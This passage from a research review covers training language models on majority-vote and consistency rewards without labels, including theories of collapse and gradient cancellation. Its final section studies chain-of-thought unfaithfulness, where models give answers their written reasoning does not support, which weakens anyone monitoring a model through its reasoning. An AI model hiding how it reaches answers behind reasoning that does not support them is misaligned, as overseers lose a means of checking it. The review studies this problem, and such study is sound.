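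Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Their algorithm compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples for the same problem. Once all the samples agree, their rewards are equal, so the problem has almost no further effect on the model. The model reaches that point quickly with 30 problems, but with thousands, new problems on which its samples disagree keep changing it.

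### A theory of how questions influence one another

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Peize Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. The model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so training on one question can change its answers to all the others.

The theory starts with a single yes/no question. Suppose the model answers yes with probability p, and the majority-vote reward uses three samples per update. When all three answers are yes, the update raises the log-odds of yes by 1 − p, multiplied by the step size. When all three are no, it lowers them by p. Two-to-one splits cancel on average. The average change, or drift, is

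F = p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The drift is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below, so it pushes the model towards whichever answer is more likely. It is strongest at p = 0.21 and p = 0.79, where its size is 0.096, and shrinks as the model becomes certain.

Now suppose a second question leans equally far towards no, and a shared parameter, such as a general bias towards the word "yes", raises the log-odds of yes on both questions. At first, the two questions pull the parameter equally hard in opposite directions, but random sampling eventually moves it a little. The table shows the drifts before and after the log-odds of yes rise by 0.2 on both questions.

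| Initial probability of yes | Drifts before the push | Drifts after the push | Net drift after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | +0.048 and −0.048 | +0.067 and −0.025 | +0.042 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.072 and −0.072 | +0.064 and −0.080 | −0.016 |

When the model is undecided, a shared push towards yes grows. The question that leans towards yes drifts faster and the other drifts more slowly, so the shared parameter moves further towards yes. When the model is confident, the questions' drift counteracts the push. The drift peaks at probabilities of 0.21 and 0.79, and a shared push grows between these values, in the unstable window.

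Each question also has its own parameters, which gradually make the model more certain of its current answer until the question leaves the window. These parameters change only when their question comes up, so with N training questions, leaving the window takes time proportional to N. The shared parameter changes with every batch, so the push grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives the push more time to grow.

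To calculate how far it grows, let a be the size of each question's log-odds, w the shared push, η the step size and λ the strength with which the shared parameter affects each question. Write F(a) for the drift at log-odds a and F′(a) for its slope. On average,

da/dt = (η/N) · F(a)

dw/dt = η · λ² · F′(a) · w

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and the step size:

d(log w)/da = λ² · N · F′(a)/F(a)

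Adding up this growth from the initial log-odds a₀ to the edge of the window shows that the push is multiplied by e^Λ, where

Λ = λ² · N · log( 0.096 / F(a₀) )

The model collapses if the push grows from its initial random size, δ, to about 1, which is enough to reverse the questions that lean the other way. Setting δ · e^Λ equal to 1 gives the critical number of questions:

N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / [ λ² · log( 0.096 / F(a₀) ) ]

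Ding checked this formula with simulations that included random samples and batches. Collapse began at a Λ of about 2.6, which corresponds to about 510 questions when λ = 0.1 and the preferred answer has an initial probability of 0.62. The simulated threshold for these values was 536 questions. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% well below the threshold but fell to 50% well above it, where agreement reached 99.9%.

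The strength of the shared parameter had the largest effect. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60, while making the batches 16 times larger only about doubled it. When every question started outside the unstable window, none changed its answer, even in much longer runs.

The simulated threshold of 536 looks similar to He and colleagues' result, but Ding chose the value of λ rather than measuring it in a language model. The qualitative support is stronger, because the theory explains why larger training sets are riskier and why models that start out less certain tend to collapse sooner, as He and colleagues also found.

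### Does the theory apply to the consistency penalty?

Ding's equations describe a majority-vote reward, but the symmetric KL penalty can also amplify a push towards the same answer on every question. Suppose two reasoning paths give yes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 on one question, and 0.4 and 0.1 on a mirror-image question. The penalty pulls a bias shared by both questions towards yes on the first and towards no on the second, each with a strength of 0.269, so the pulls cancel. After a push towards yes raises all the log-odds by 0.2, the pulls are 0.272 towards yes and 0.255 towards no, so the push grows. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.95 on one question and 0.05 and 0.01 on the other, the penalty counteracts the push.

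This calculation shows only that a shared push can grow. The penalty also draws the paths for each question together and has no effect once they match, so a collapse would require the shared push to grow large enough before then. That could have happened to MedGemma, where two wordings of a question served as the two paths, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Testing the theory on a small network

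Ding also tested the majority-vote reward on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The network received six digits and had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with labels, until its accuracy was between 82% and 92%, and then switched to the majority-vote reward.

To test whether a shared bias causes the collapse, Ding built a version of the network that can't have one. It processes each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracts the second result from the first, so any change that raises both results equally cancels out. None of the 168 runs with this network collapsed. Ding then put a shared bias back in. When this bias influenced answers at least as strongly as training on a question influenced the answer to that same question, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

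Dataset size also had the same effect on the ordinary network. In one set of runs, the network never collapsed with 16 training questions and always collapsed with 512 or more.

These experiments are strong evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse, but the theory was less successful at predicting when it would happen. Ding measured each network before the reward training and used a simulation to predict the usual outcome for each setting and dataset size. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, while predicting a collapse every time would have been right in 73%. They still ranked the runs by risk fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87.

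Most of the wrong predictions underestimated the risk of collapse. One network started with nearly all its answers outside the unstable window and should have been safe, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. In some other networks, training changed how strongly the questions influenced one another, which the predictions did not account for. Ding did not test the theory on a pretrained language model, whose answers can share many more kinds of bias.

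### Rewarding varied answers

The theory suggests a remedy that needs no labels. Ding added a bonus for varied answers across questions, equal to a weight β times the entropy of each batch's average answer distribution. For yes/no questions, the bonus is highest when the average probability of yes is 50%. The model can still become certain about individual questions, but a general shift towards yes lowers the bonus. In the simplified simulations, a β of 0.5 or more prevented collapse and preserved accuracy.

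The bonus stopped the Transformer from giving the same answer to every question. Seven of eight runs collapsed without it, and none of 24 did with a weight of 0.5 or more. But accuracy still fell to about chance. The network confidently answered yes about as often as no, in a pattern unrelated to the sums.

According to Ding, a network has many shared directions, which are parameter changes that affect many questions at once. The bonus blocks the direction that moves every answer the same way, but the strongest of the others can then dominate training. For example, another direction might move half the answers towards yes and half towards no, which leaves the bonus at its maximum.

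The bonus also assumes that the correct answers are fairly balanced. If 90% of them were yes, the bonus would push a model that had learned this towards answering no too often. A label term avoids both problems because it penalises wrong answers whatever pattern they form. Detecting such failures also requires labels, since the agreement between samples and the overall mix of answers would both look normal.

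## When can agreement replace correct answers as the training signal?

Training with a majority-vote reward can end in collapse, but before that it often improves a model almost as much as training with labels does. This is puzzling because the vote uses only the model's own samples and so adds no new information about the question. One explanation is that each training update combines many questions, and the errors from their wrong votes largely cancel out. If so, agreement can replace labels when the model's mistakes differ from question to question, but not when many questions share the same mistake.

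### Gains beyond the model's own vote

Zuo and colleagues used this reward to train models on benchmark questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. It fell slightly on GPQA-Diamond, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

On MATH-500, the trained model's accuracy rose above 66.4%, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 of the original model's samples. Training must therefore have done more than teach the model to always give its most common answer. Training with labels on the same questions worked only slightly better than training with the agreement reward. Models trained on one benchmark also improved on the others.

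Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged over 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems in about 620 tokens, so it may partly have learned to finish its answers within the limit. On the hardest problems, where the model had less knowledge to build on, its accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

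A wrong vote can still give correct rewards, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Any sample whose answer differs from the vote gets a reward of 0, and that reward is correct if the sample is also wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, its vote was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

Reward accuracy can be misleading when the most common answer is treated as correct. Suppose 10 of 100 samples are right, 17 share the most common wrong answer, and 73 give other wrong answers. The 73 rightly get a reward of 0, so 73% of the rewards are correct. But only the 17 get a reward of 1, so the update makes their wrong answer more likely.

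### What a vote can teach about one question

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. He and colleagues also prove this.

In practice, a finite sample can also produce a majority that differs from the model's most likely answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. If each of m samples is right with probability ρ, the chance V that the vote misses the more likely answer is at most

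V ≤ exp( −2m · (ρ − ½)² )

The vote is wrong with probability V when the more likely answer is right, and with probability 1 − V when that answer is wrong. For example, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 101 lowers the vote's error rate from 32% to 2% if ρ is 0.6, but raises it from 68% to 98% if ρ is 0.4.

Their own training method makes more cautious updates on questions where the votes are scattered. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests. But it can't correct a decisive wrong majority, which looks just as reliable as a right one. This problem is likely to be worse on complex tasks, where right answers are often in the minority, as Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting*.

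*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that the vote's reward contains no more information about whether a sample is right than the sample itself does. This limit is weak because a sample's text already determines whether it is right.

All of these results treat each question separately, so they can't explain why a model's accuracy rises above that of its original votes, or why it improves on questions it never trained on.

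### How wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the explanation is how training combines the questions in a batch. For each question, training calculates a gradient, here the direction in which to change the parameters to increase the reward. It then adds up the gradients for all the questions in the batch and makes a single update. Because this update changes parameters that all the questions share, it can spread better reasoning across them as well as a constant answer.

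In measurements on three models, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question when batches contained 64 to 128 questions. With batches of eight, it accounted for 3% to 30%.

A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question in a large batch. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

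To compare training on votes with training on labels, they split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_label + E

G_label is the update that training on the labels would produce for the same samples, and E is the component of the majority-vote update perpendicular to G_label. The shrinkage β is the fraction of G_label missing from the majority-vote update. Moderate shrinkage acts like a smaller training step. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of G_label, and it measures how far the majority-vote update moves the model away from the direction of G_label.

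Suppose a fraction ε of the B questions in a batch have a wrong majority. Then

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [ 1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e ] / [ 1 + (B − 1)ρ_g ]

Here s_e is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong vote, and s_g is the typical size of one question's labelled gradient. The alignment ρ_e is the average similarity in direction between the errors from two questions, and ρ_g is the same average for their labelled gradients. An alignment of 0 means the directions are, on average, not similar.

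Unrelated errors partly cancel when added. A hundred errors of length 1 typically add up to a length of about 10 if their directions are unrelated, but to 100 if they share a direction. Labelled gradients share a direction because better reasoning on one question tends to help with others. In a large enough batch, their sum is therefore larger than the sum of unrelated errors, however many votes are wrong.

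The table shows the misdirection when 30% of votes are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02. Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ_g close to this on questions where the majority answer was right.

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors with a shared direction (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The misdirection keeps falling towards zero if the errors are unrelated, but if they share a direction, it can't fall below ε · (s_e/s_g) · √(ρ_e/ρ_g), which is 0.30 in this example. Only a lower error rate or less similar errors would reduce this limit.

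For example, suppose a model adds successive discounts together, so it answers that two 20% discounts make 40% off, when they make 36%. Training on agreement would then reward the same mistake on every question about successive discounts, and adding more of these questions to the batch wouldn't cancel it.

### Testing the explanation

Wilson and colleagues compared the two updates in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Even two labelled updates point in somewhat different directions when they come from different questions. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and corrected for this variation:

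corrected cosine = X / √(Y · Z)

X is the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the labelled update on the other. Y is the cosine between the two halves' labelled updates, and Z is the cosine between their majority-vote updates. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X / √(YZ) = 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) = 0.997.

The corrected cosine between the average updates was within 0.013 of 1 for all five models, and every 95% confidence interval included 1. But some intervals were wide. The interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ran from 0.92 to 1.07, so its average updates could still differ in direction by more than 20 degrees.

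The comparison also left out questions on which the model's samples were all correct or all incorrect, because labels produce no update on them, although votes still can. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine hardly changed, but the misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra votes added noise but did not consistently shift the average update's direction.

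To test whether the number of errors or their pattern matters more, the researchers flipped some of the labelled rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They chose the flips either at random or by length, punishing the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the corrected cosine between each resulting update and the original labelled update.

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips based on length |
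|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips didn't change the direction of the average update. (At 30%, the updates were too noisy for a confidence interval, and any cosine estimate above 1 is an error, since a true cosine can't exceed 1.) Flipping the same number of labels based on length eventually made the update point against the labels. The other models showed the same difference between random and length-based flips.

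Random flips still weaken the training signal. If each reward flips with probability ε, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size. With 30% random flips, the average update keeps its direction but only 40% of its size, and the signal is noisier.

Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's samples. Its errors behaved like random flips, since those from different questions were no more alike than random rewards would produce. Rewards that favoured one kind of output on every question did worse. The corrected cosine was 0.969 for a confidence reward, after an adjustment for length, and −0.415 for a reward based on length alone.

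These experiments strongly support the claim that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. But the length rule is artificial, and Wilson and colleagues didn't test a subject in which a model has widespread misconceptions.

### Why training on labels still ends ahead

Two training runs can take similar steps and still produce different results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with majority votes and once with labels, using the same 256 questions at each step. The table shows the model's accuracy gain on MATH-500, in percentage points, after 20 steps.

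| Measure | Majority votes | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Vote over 64 answers | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Training with the majority-vote reward produced about nine-tenths of the gain from training with labels when the model was scored on a single answer, but only about a quarter when it was scored on a vote across several answers. The training mostly made the model more likely to give the answers its votes already favoured.

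It did correct some wrong majorities, though. On the 134 hardest problems, the original model's majority vote was wrong 66 times, and 13 of these votes became right. Only 3 of the 68 right votes became wrong. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions left labels ahead by about as much, so batch size doesn't seem to explain why they did better. Part of the gap may arise because errors from different training steps were slightly aligned. The average cosine between them was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for labelled gradients. Over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would.

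Agreement also rose more than accuracy in the run trained on majority votes. At the start, the average majority-vote reward was 0.09 higher than accuracy on the training questions. The gap grew to 0.15 in that run but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 in the run trained on labels. The majority-vote reward rose almost as fast in the label run, so learning the right answers made the model more consistent even though that run did not reward consistency.

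The runs lasted only 26 steps, far fewer than Shafayat and colleagues' model took to collapse. Their model also trained in much smaller batches, of 16 questions. In the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the shared part of the labelled gradients became dominant only in batches of about 40 to 70. The small batches may therefore have made the errors in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment more harmful, but nobody has repeated it with larger batches.

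Storing the original model's votes instead of renewing them may make training safer but slower. Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse by storing the votes. Wilson and colleagues found that, by step 20, the original model's votes were almost as accurate as fresh ones but delivered only 63% of the labelled update, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

These training results come from one model, with only two runs per reward. Qwen models can also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the match between votes and labels may be weaker in other model families.

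### Looking for agreement within a path

Zhang, Yao and colleagues tried to get more information from each reasoning path than just its final answer. Their method, CoVo, stops at several points along a path and measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer that the sampled paths reached. The path's consistency is the share of these points at which its own final answer is the most probable. Its volatility is the position of the last point at which another answer was more probable, divided by the number of points.

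Suppose a path has ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and another answer is ahead at points 0, 2 and 4. The path's consistency is then 0.7 and its volatility 0.4.

Correct reasoning paths tended to settle on their answers earlier than incorrect ones. On MMLU, a set of questions from many subjects, average consistency was 0.82 for correct paths and 0.24 for incorrect ones. On MATH-500, average volatility was 0.27 for correct paths and 0.82 for incorrect ones. But the method concentrates on questions where the paths disagree, so it offers little help when every path makes the same mistake.

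CoVo groups the paths by final answer and gives each group a single reward. It represents each path as an arrow with the path's consistency as its length and its volatility as its angle, adds up the arrows, and divides the length of the sum by the number of paths. If all the paths in a group have the same volatility, the arrows point in the same direction and the reward is their average consistency. A group of paths that all settle late is therefore not penalized for it. Even when two paths with a consistency of 0.8 have volatilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the reward falls only from 0.80 to 0.76.

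A further bonus for improbable reasoning steps encourages the model to explore. The complete method scored about the same as training with a majority-vote reward or with labels. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | CoVo | Majority vote | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

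CoVo's lead over majority voting is only one or two questions out of 500. Its main advantage may be stability, since its rewards stayed more accurate during training. Those rewards still rely on information from the same model, which can settle early and firmly on a wrong answer.

### Agreement with a rephrased question or an older model

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes votes from a source other than the samples being rewarded. In one version, the model answers a question and a rephrased copy of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. This can expose mistakes that depend on wording, but not a misconception that affects both wordings. A model that answers 1 to every question also still earns the full reward.

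Another version takes the votes from a teacher, a second copy of the model that changes more slowly. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the student's:

new teacher = α · old teacher + (1 − α) · student

The weight α increases during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. A sudden shift in the student towards one answer therefore has little immediate effect on the votes. But because the teacher learns only from the student, it would gradually absorb a lasting shift. Using this teacher is a compromise between fresh votes, which can collapse along with the model, and stored votes, which go out of date.

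The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the MATH collection. The last column is the average of the other four.

| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 | 60.3 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 | 58.6 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 | 60.3 |
| Slow-moving teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 | 60.3 |
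| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 | 59.9 |

All three versions scored nearly as well on average as training on labels, but only because they did better on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. Training on labels scored higher on the other three. Combining rephrasing with the teacher didn't improve the average, although the two methods guard against different problems.

### Agreement across languages

A different view of a question helps most when the model is more reliable in that view. In the clearest example, *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, the model translates 1,000 English maths questions into other languages and answers each version 32 times. Each sample's reward is the logarithm of its answer's share in a target distribution, which can come from the same language, English, or all the languages combined.

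Average accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school maths problems, rose by 7.8 to 21.7 points in three Qwen2.5 models trained with the combined target. The choice of target mattered much more for the 7B model than for the 1.5B model. The table shows the average gains in points.

| Target distribution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| English | 7.3 | 16.8 |
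| All languages | 7.8 | 15.4 |

Before training, the 7B model solved 78.6% of the problems in English but only 30.0% in Bengali, so the English answers contained information that the Bengali ones lacked. Training with the combined target raised accuracy to 54.8% in Bengali but only to 81.8% in English. Much of the gain seems to come from transferring an ability the model already had. However, accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 17.6%.

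Unlike these methods, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information from outside the model. It checks answers with an external tool, which can overrule the most common answer when it is wrong. This is closer to using labels than to adding more agreement, and it requires questions that a tool can check.

### Would errors cancel under a consistency penalty?

Wilson and colleagues didn't test a symmetric KL penalty, and their main result doesn't directly apply to one. When the majority answer is right, a majority-vote reward is identical to a labelled one, so the update already includes much of what the model would learn from labels. The penalty doesn't overlap with labels in this way. If every path gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, training on labels would raise that probability, and training on votes usually would too, but the penalty wouldn't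 change it.

The consistency penalty's gradients add across the questions in a batch. On some questions the gradient moves the reasoning paths towards a right answer, and on others towards a wrong one. If the gradients towards wrong answers are unrelated, they cancel in a large batch, but so do any gradients towards right answers that have no direction in common. The penalty can therefore improve accuracy on new questions only if the gradients from many questions share a useful direction.

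The penalty tends to favour the more confident path, which could give it a harmful shared direction. The closest comparison in Wilson and colleagues' experiments is the reward for confidence. After the adjustment for length, its corrected cosine was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 for the Llama models. The comparison is loose because that reward also changes which reasoning a model writes. But MedGemma, when trained with the penalty alone, collapsed to answering yes to every question, which also suggests a shared direction.

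In MCC-KD, labels provide most of the training signal, and the penalty only adjusts it. To find out what the adjustment does, researchers could use Wilson and colleagues' method to calculate the gradients of the cross-entropy and the penalty separately for the same reasoning paths. A corrected cosine near 1 between the two gradients would mean that the penalty mostly reinforces the labels, so a larger training step might achieve the same result. A cosine near 0 would mean that the penalty changes the model in a different way, and only accuracy on new questions could show whether that change was useful.

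## Does the penalty teach a model to ignore its own reasoning?

The consistency penalty can reduce faithfulness if a model satisfies it by giving answers that its written reasoning doesn't support. That matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to check or monitor the model. This effect is mathematically possible, but we have so far found no study that measures faithfulness before and after training with the penalty. The nearest evidence comes from methods that train for the opposite property, or that reward a model when its answer matches its reasoning.

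### How the penalty limits a path's influence

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. For a fixed question x, write p_r for the answer distribution after path r, and P for the marginal one. The mutual information between the path R and the answer A is the average KL divergence from each path's answer distribution to the marginal:

I(A; R | x) = Σ π(r | x) · KL(p_r ‖ P), where the sum runs over all paths r.

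Now draw a second path s independently of the first. P is the average of p_s over all such draws. KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence from p_r to an average of distributions is never larger than the average of the divergences to each of them. So

I(A; R | x) ≤ average of KL(p_r ‖ p_s) = average of ½ [ KL(p_r ‖ p_s) + KL(p_s ‖ p_r) ]

The last step holds because both paths come from the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the average. Half the symmetric KL, averaged over pairs of paths, is therefore at least as large as the mutual information, so driving this average to zero over all paths makes the answer independent of which path the model wrote.

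For the three paths about Henry's trip, the mutual information is 0.49 and the average halved symmetric KL is 1.41. If training cut that average to 0.01, the mutual information could be no higher than 0.01. Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to bound differences in probability, then implies that a path would shift the probability of any answer by at most about 0.07 on average. Before training, the faulty path shifts the probability of the answer 25 by 0.60.

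A model that follows its reasoning on all three paths therefore can't have a penalty near zero. The label loss creates the same conflict because it also raises the probability of 25 after the faulty path.

A model can have low mutual information and still use its reasoning. If every path is sound and ends in 25, a model that copies its answer from the path also has a mutual information of zero. The bound also covers only the paths in the average, so a model could still respond to a kind of mistake that never appeared in training.

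Ignoring a mistake can even make a model more accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 when it adds up the perimeter, without mentioning the error. The final answer is right, but a reader can't tell from the text where the 13 came from.

### Does training only on correct paths solve the problem?

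Chen and colleagues kept only paths that ended in the right answer. This removes the direct conflict, because a model can then follow every path without being penalized. But a model that answers from the question alone can also avoid the penalty.

The penalty can even favour the second model. Suppose one correct path adds 3 to the log-odds of the right answer, another adds only 1 because the model finds it harder to follow, and the question by itself adds nothing. The symmetric KL is 0.44. If the model learns to add 2 from the question alone, both totals rise by 2 and the penalty falls to 0.08. After a faulty path that subtracts 1, the probability of the right answer also rises, from 27% to 73%. The model could instead learn to read the harder path better, so that both paths add 3. This would remove the penalty entirely and make the answer depend more on the reasoning. Either change lowers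 the penalty, so the result depends on which is easier to learn.

An experiment without a penalty gives some idea of when models take the shortcut. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small Transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, in which every result is the remainder after division by 97. Each example had a question (such as 2 × 9 − 19), one reasoning step (18 − 19) and an answer (96). In some examples, they replaced the intermediate result (here 18) with a random number but left the answer correct. After training, they changed that number in the model's own reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed.

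With clean data, the models calculated the answer from the written step, although calculating it directly from the question would have fitted the data equally well. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simple rules, because working from the step takes one operation instead of two. Models stayed faithful to the step more readily when questions had three operations. But once the share of wrong steps passed a critical level, the models learned to skip the step and work from the question.

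This is fairly reassuring for MCC-KD, whose training paths mostly had correct reasoning. But its filter kept any faulty path that reached the right answer, the kind of example that taught these small models to skip the reasoning. The risk is probably greater for questions a model can answer with little reasoning, such as five-option commonsense questions, than for long calculations.

### Training the answer to change when the reasoning breaks

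Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, reverse the sign of the penalty. Their method, counterfactual sensitivity regularisation, rewards a model for changing its answer distribution when someone corrupts its reasoning. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a reasoning path r for the question, and training computes the answer distribution and the label loss.
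2. A small editing model changes one or more critical parts of the path, for example by swapping a plus for a minus, to make a corrupted path r′.
3. A checking program tests whether the original path was valid and the corrupted one isn't. If either test fails, training uses the label loss alone.
4. Otherwise, the model computes a second answer distribution after r′, and training subtracts the divergence between the two:

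L = −log p(label | x, r) − λ · KL( p(· | x, r) ‖ p(· | x, r′) )

Akter and colleagues measured sensitivity as the share of correctly answered questions on which a logical edit changes the answer. For Llama-2-13B on GSM8K, sensitivity rose from 22.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 85.1%, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. The weight λ was 0.5, and doubling it reduced accuracy to 76.8% and sensitivity to 78.9%.

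Majority voting also helped the new model more, adding 5.2 points to its accuracy compared with 2.8 for the ordinary model. In MCC-KD, by contrast, training for agreement more than halved the gain from voting. The two studies used different models and tests, but their results fit the idea that voting helps more when reasoning paths can still lead to different answers.

The size of the gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. In one example, Jessie has $20 and buys four packs of crayons at $2 each. The original path ends with 20 − 8 = 12. The corrupted path changes this to "20 + 8 = 12" and ends by stating that Jessie has 12 dollars left. The ordinary model still answers 12, which Akter and colleagues treat as ignoring the reasoning, while their model answers 28. But the ordinary model may have copied the 12 from the last line of the corrupted path, which is also a way of depending on the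 text. Their model has learned to redo the final calculation and disregard the stated result.

The objective also rewards any change in the answer, even if the new answer isn't the one the corrupted path implies. Because KL has no upper limit, this reward can become larger than the label loss. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.99 after the original path. Cutting that answer's probability after the corrupted path from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the KL from 4.5 to 6.8, which lowers the total loss by 1.1. Raising its probability after the original path from 0.99 to 1 would lower the total loss by only 0.01. JS divergence avoids this problem because it is bounded, and the method scored nearly as well with it, reaching a sensitivity of 83.7% and an accuracy of 80.3%.

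The objective also rewards the model for changing its answer when an edit breaks only one of two separate routes to it, even though the answer should stay the same. On GSM8K problems with redundant paths, sensitivity was 52.1%, compared with 89.2% when the edit changed a step that mattered. It isn't clear how common redundant paths are, since the paper reports them in 4.7% of GSM8K cases in one analysis and 18.9% in another.

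Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *CRoS*. They found that rewards based on deleting steps or inserting errors can make models explore less and correct themselves less often. A model that notices an inserted error and recovers from it keeps its answer, so such a reward counts the recovery as a failure. Their alternative shuffles the steps and rewards correct solutions whose answer then becomes less probable. Gemma-3-4B trained this way reached 46.8% on five unfamiliar sets of logic problems and games, compared with 41.8% when the reward depended only on correct answers and 43.0% with a reward based on inserted errors. However, CRoS measures the effect of shuffling with a frozen copy of the original model, so the reward favours solutions whose order matters to that copy and doesn't directly test whether the trained model relies on the steps it writes.

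### Matching each answer to its own path

Other methods compare a model's answer with the reasoning it has just written, to address answers that don't follow from that reasoning. Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse when it rewards only the final answer, because a correct answer then earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning supports it.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers multiple-choice questions about images and videos. Their method, ACRE, keeps the reasoning path fixed, shuffles the answer options and has the model answer again, whereas the consistency penalty keeps the question fixed and varies the path. The extra reward is 1 if both answers are right, 0.9 if exactly one is right, and 0.3 if the model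 gives the same wrong answer twice.

The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged that the answer matched the reasoning, and how often the answer stayed the same after shuffling. MathVista contains visual maths problems, and MMVU contains expert-level questions about videos.

| Training | Answer matches path, MathVista | Answer matches path, MMVU | Same answer after shuffling, MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
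| Supervised only | 85.2% | 82.3% | 31.4% |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| Then ACRE instead | 87.5% | 82.8% | 74.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made answers match the reasoning less often, and ACRE reversed the decline. People who checked 50 responses from each benchmark found the same pattern. ACRE was also more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning, by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on maths.

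The shuffling test has a flaw similar to the one in the example about Jessie. According to Huang and colleagues, supervised reasoning often ends with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)". If the options then move and the model copies the C, it fails the test even though it is following the text literally. A model that ignores its reasoning and answers from the video can still pass. Judging whether the path matches the answer is more relevant here, but it can't show that the reasoning caused the answer either.

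In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly reward agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer. They first had GPT-5 compare the two in about 719,000 responses that Qwen vision-language models wrote during reinforcement learning. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. When the two disagreed, the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning, which suggests that the models reached answers in ways they didn't write down.

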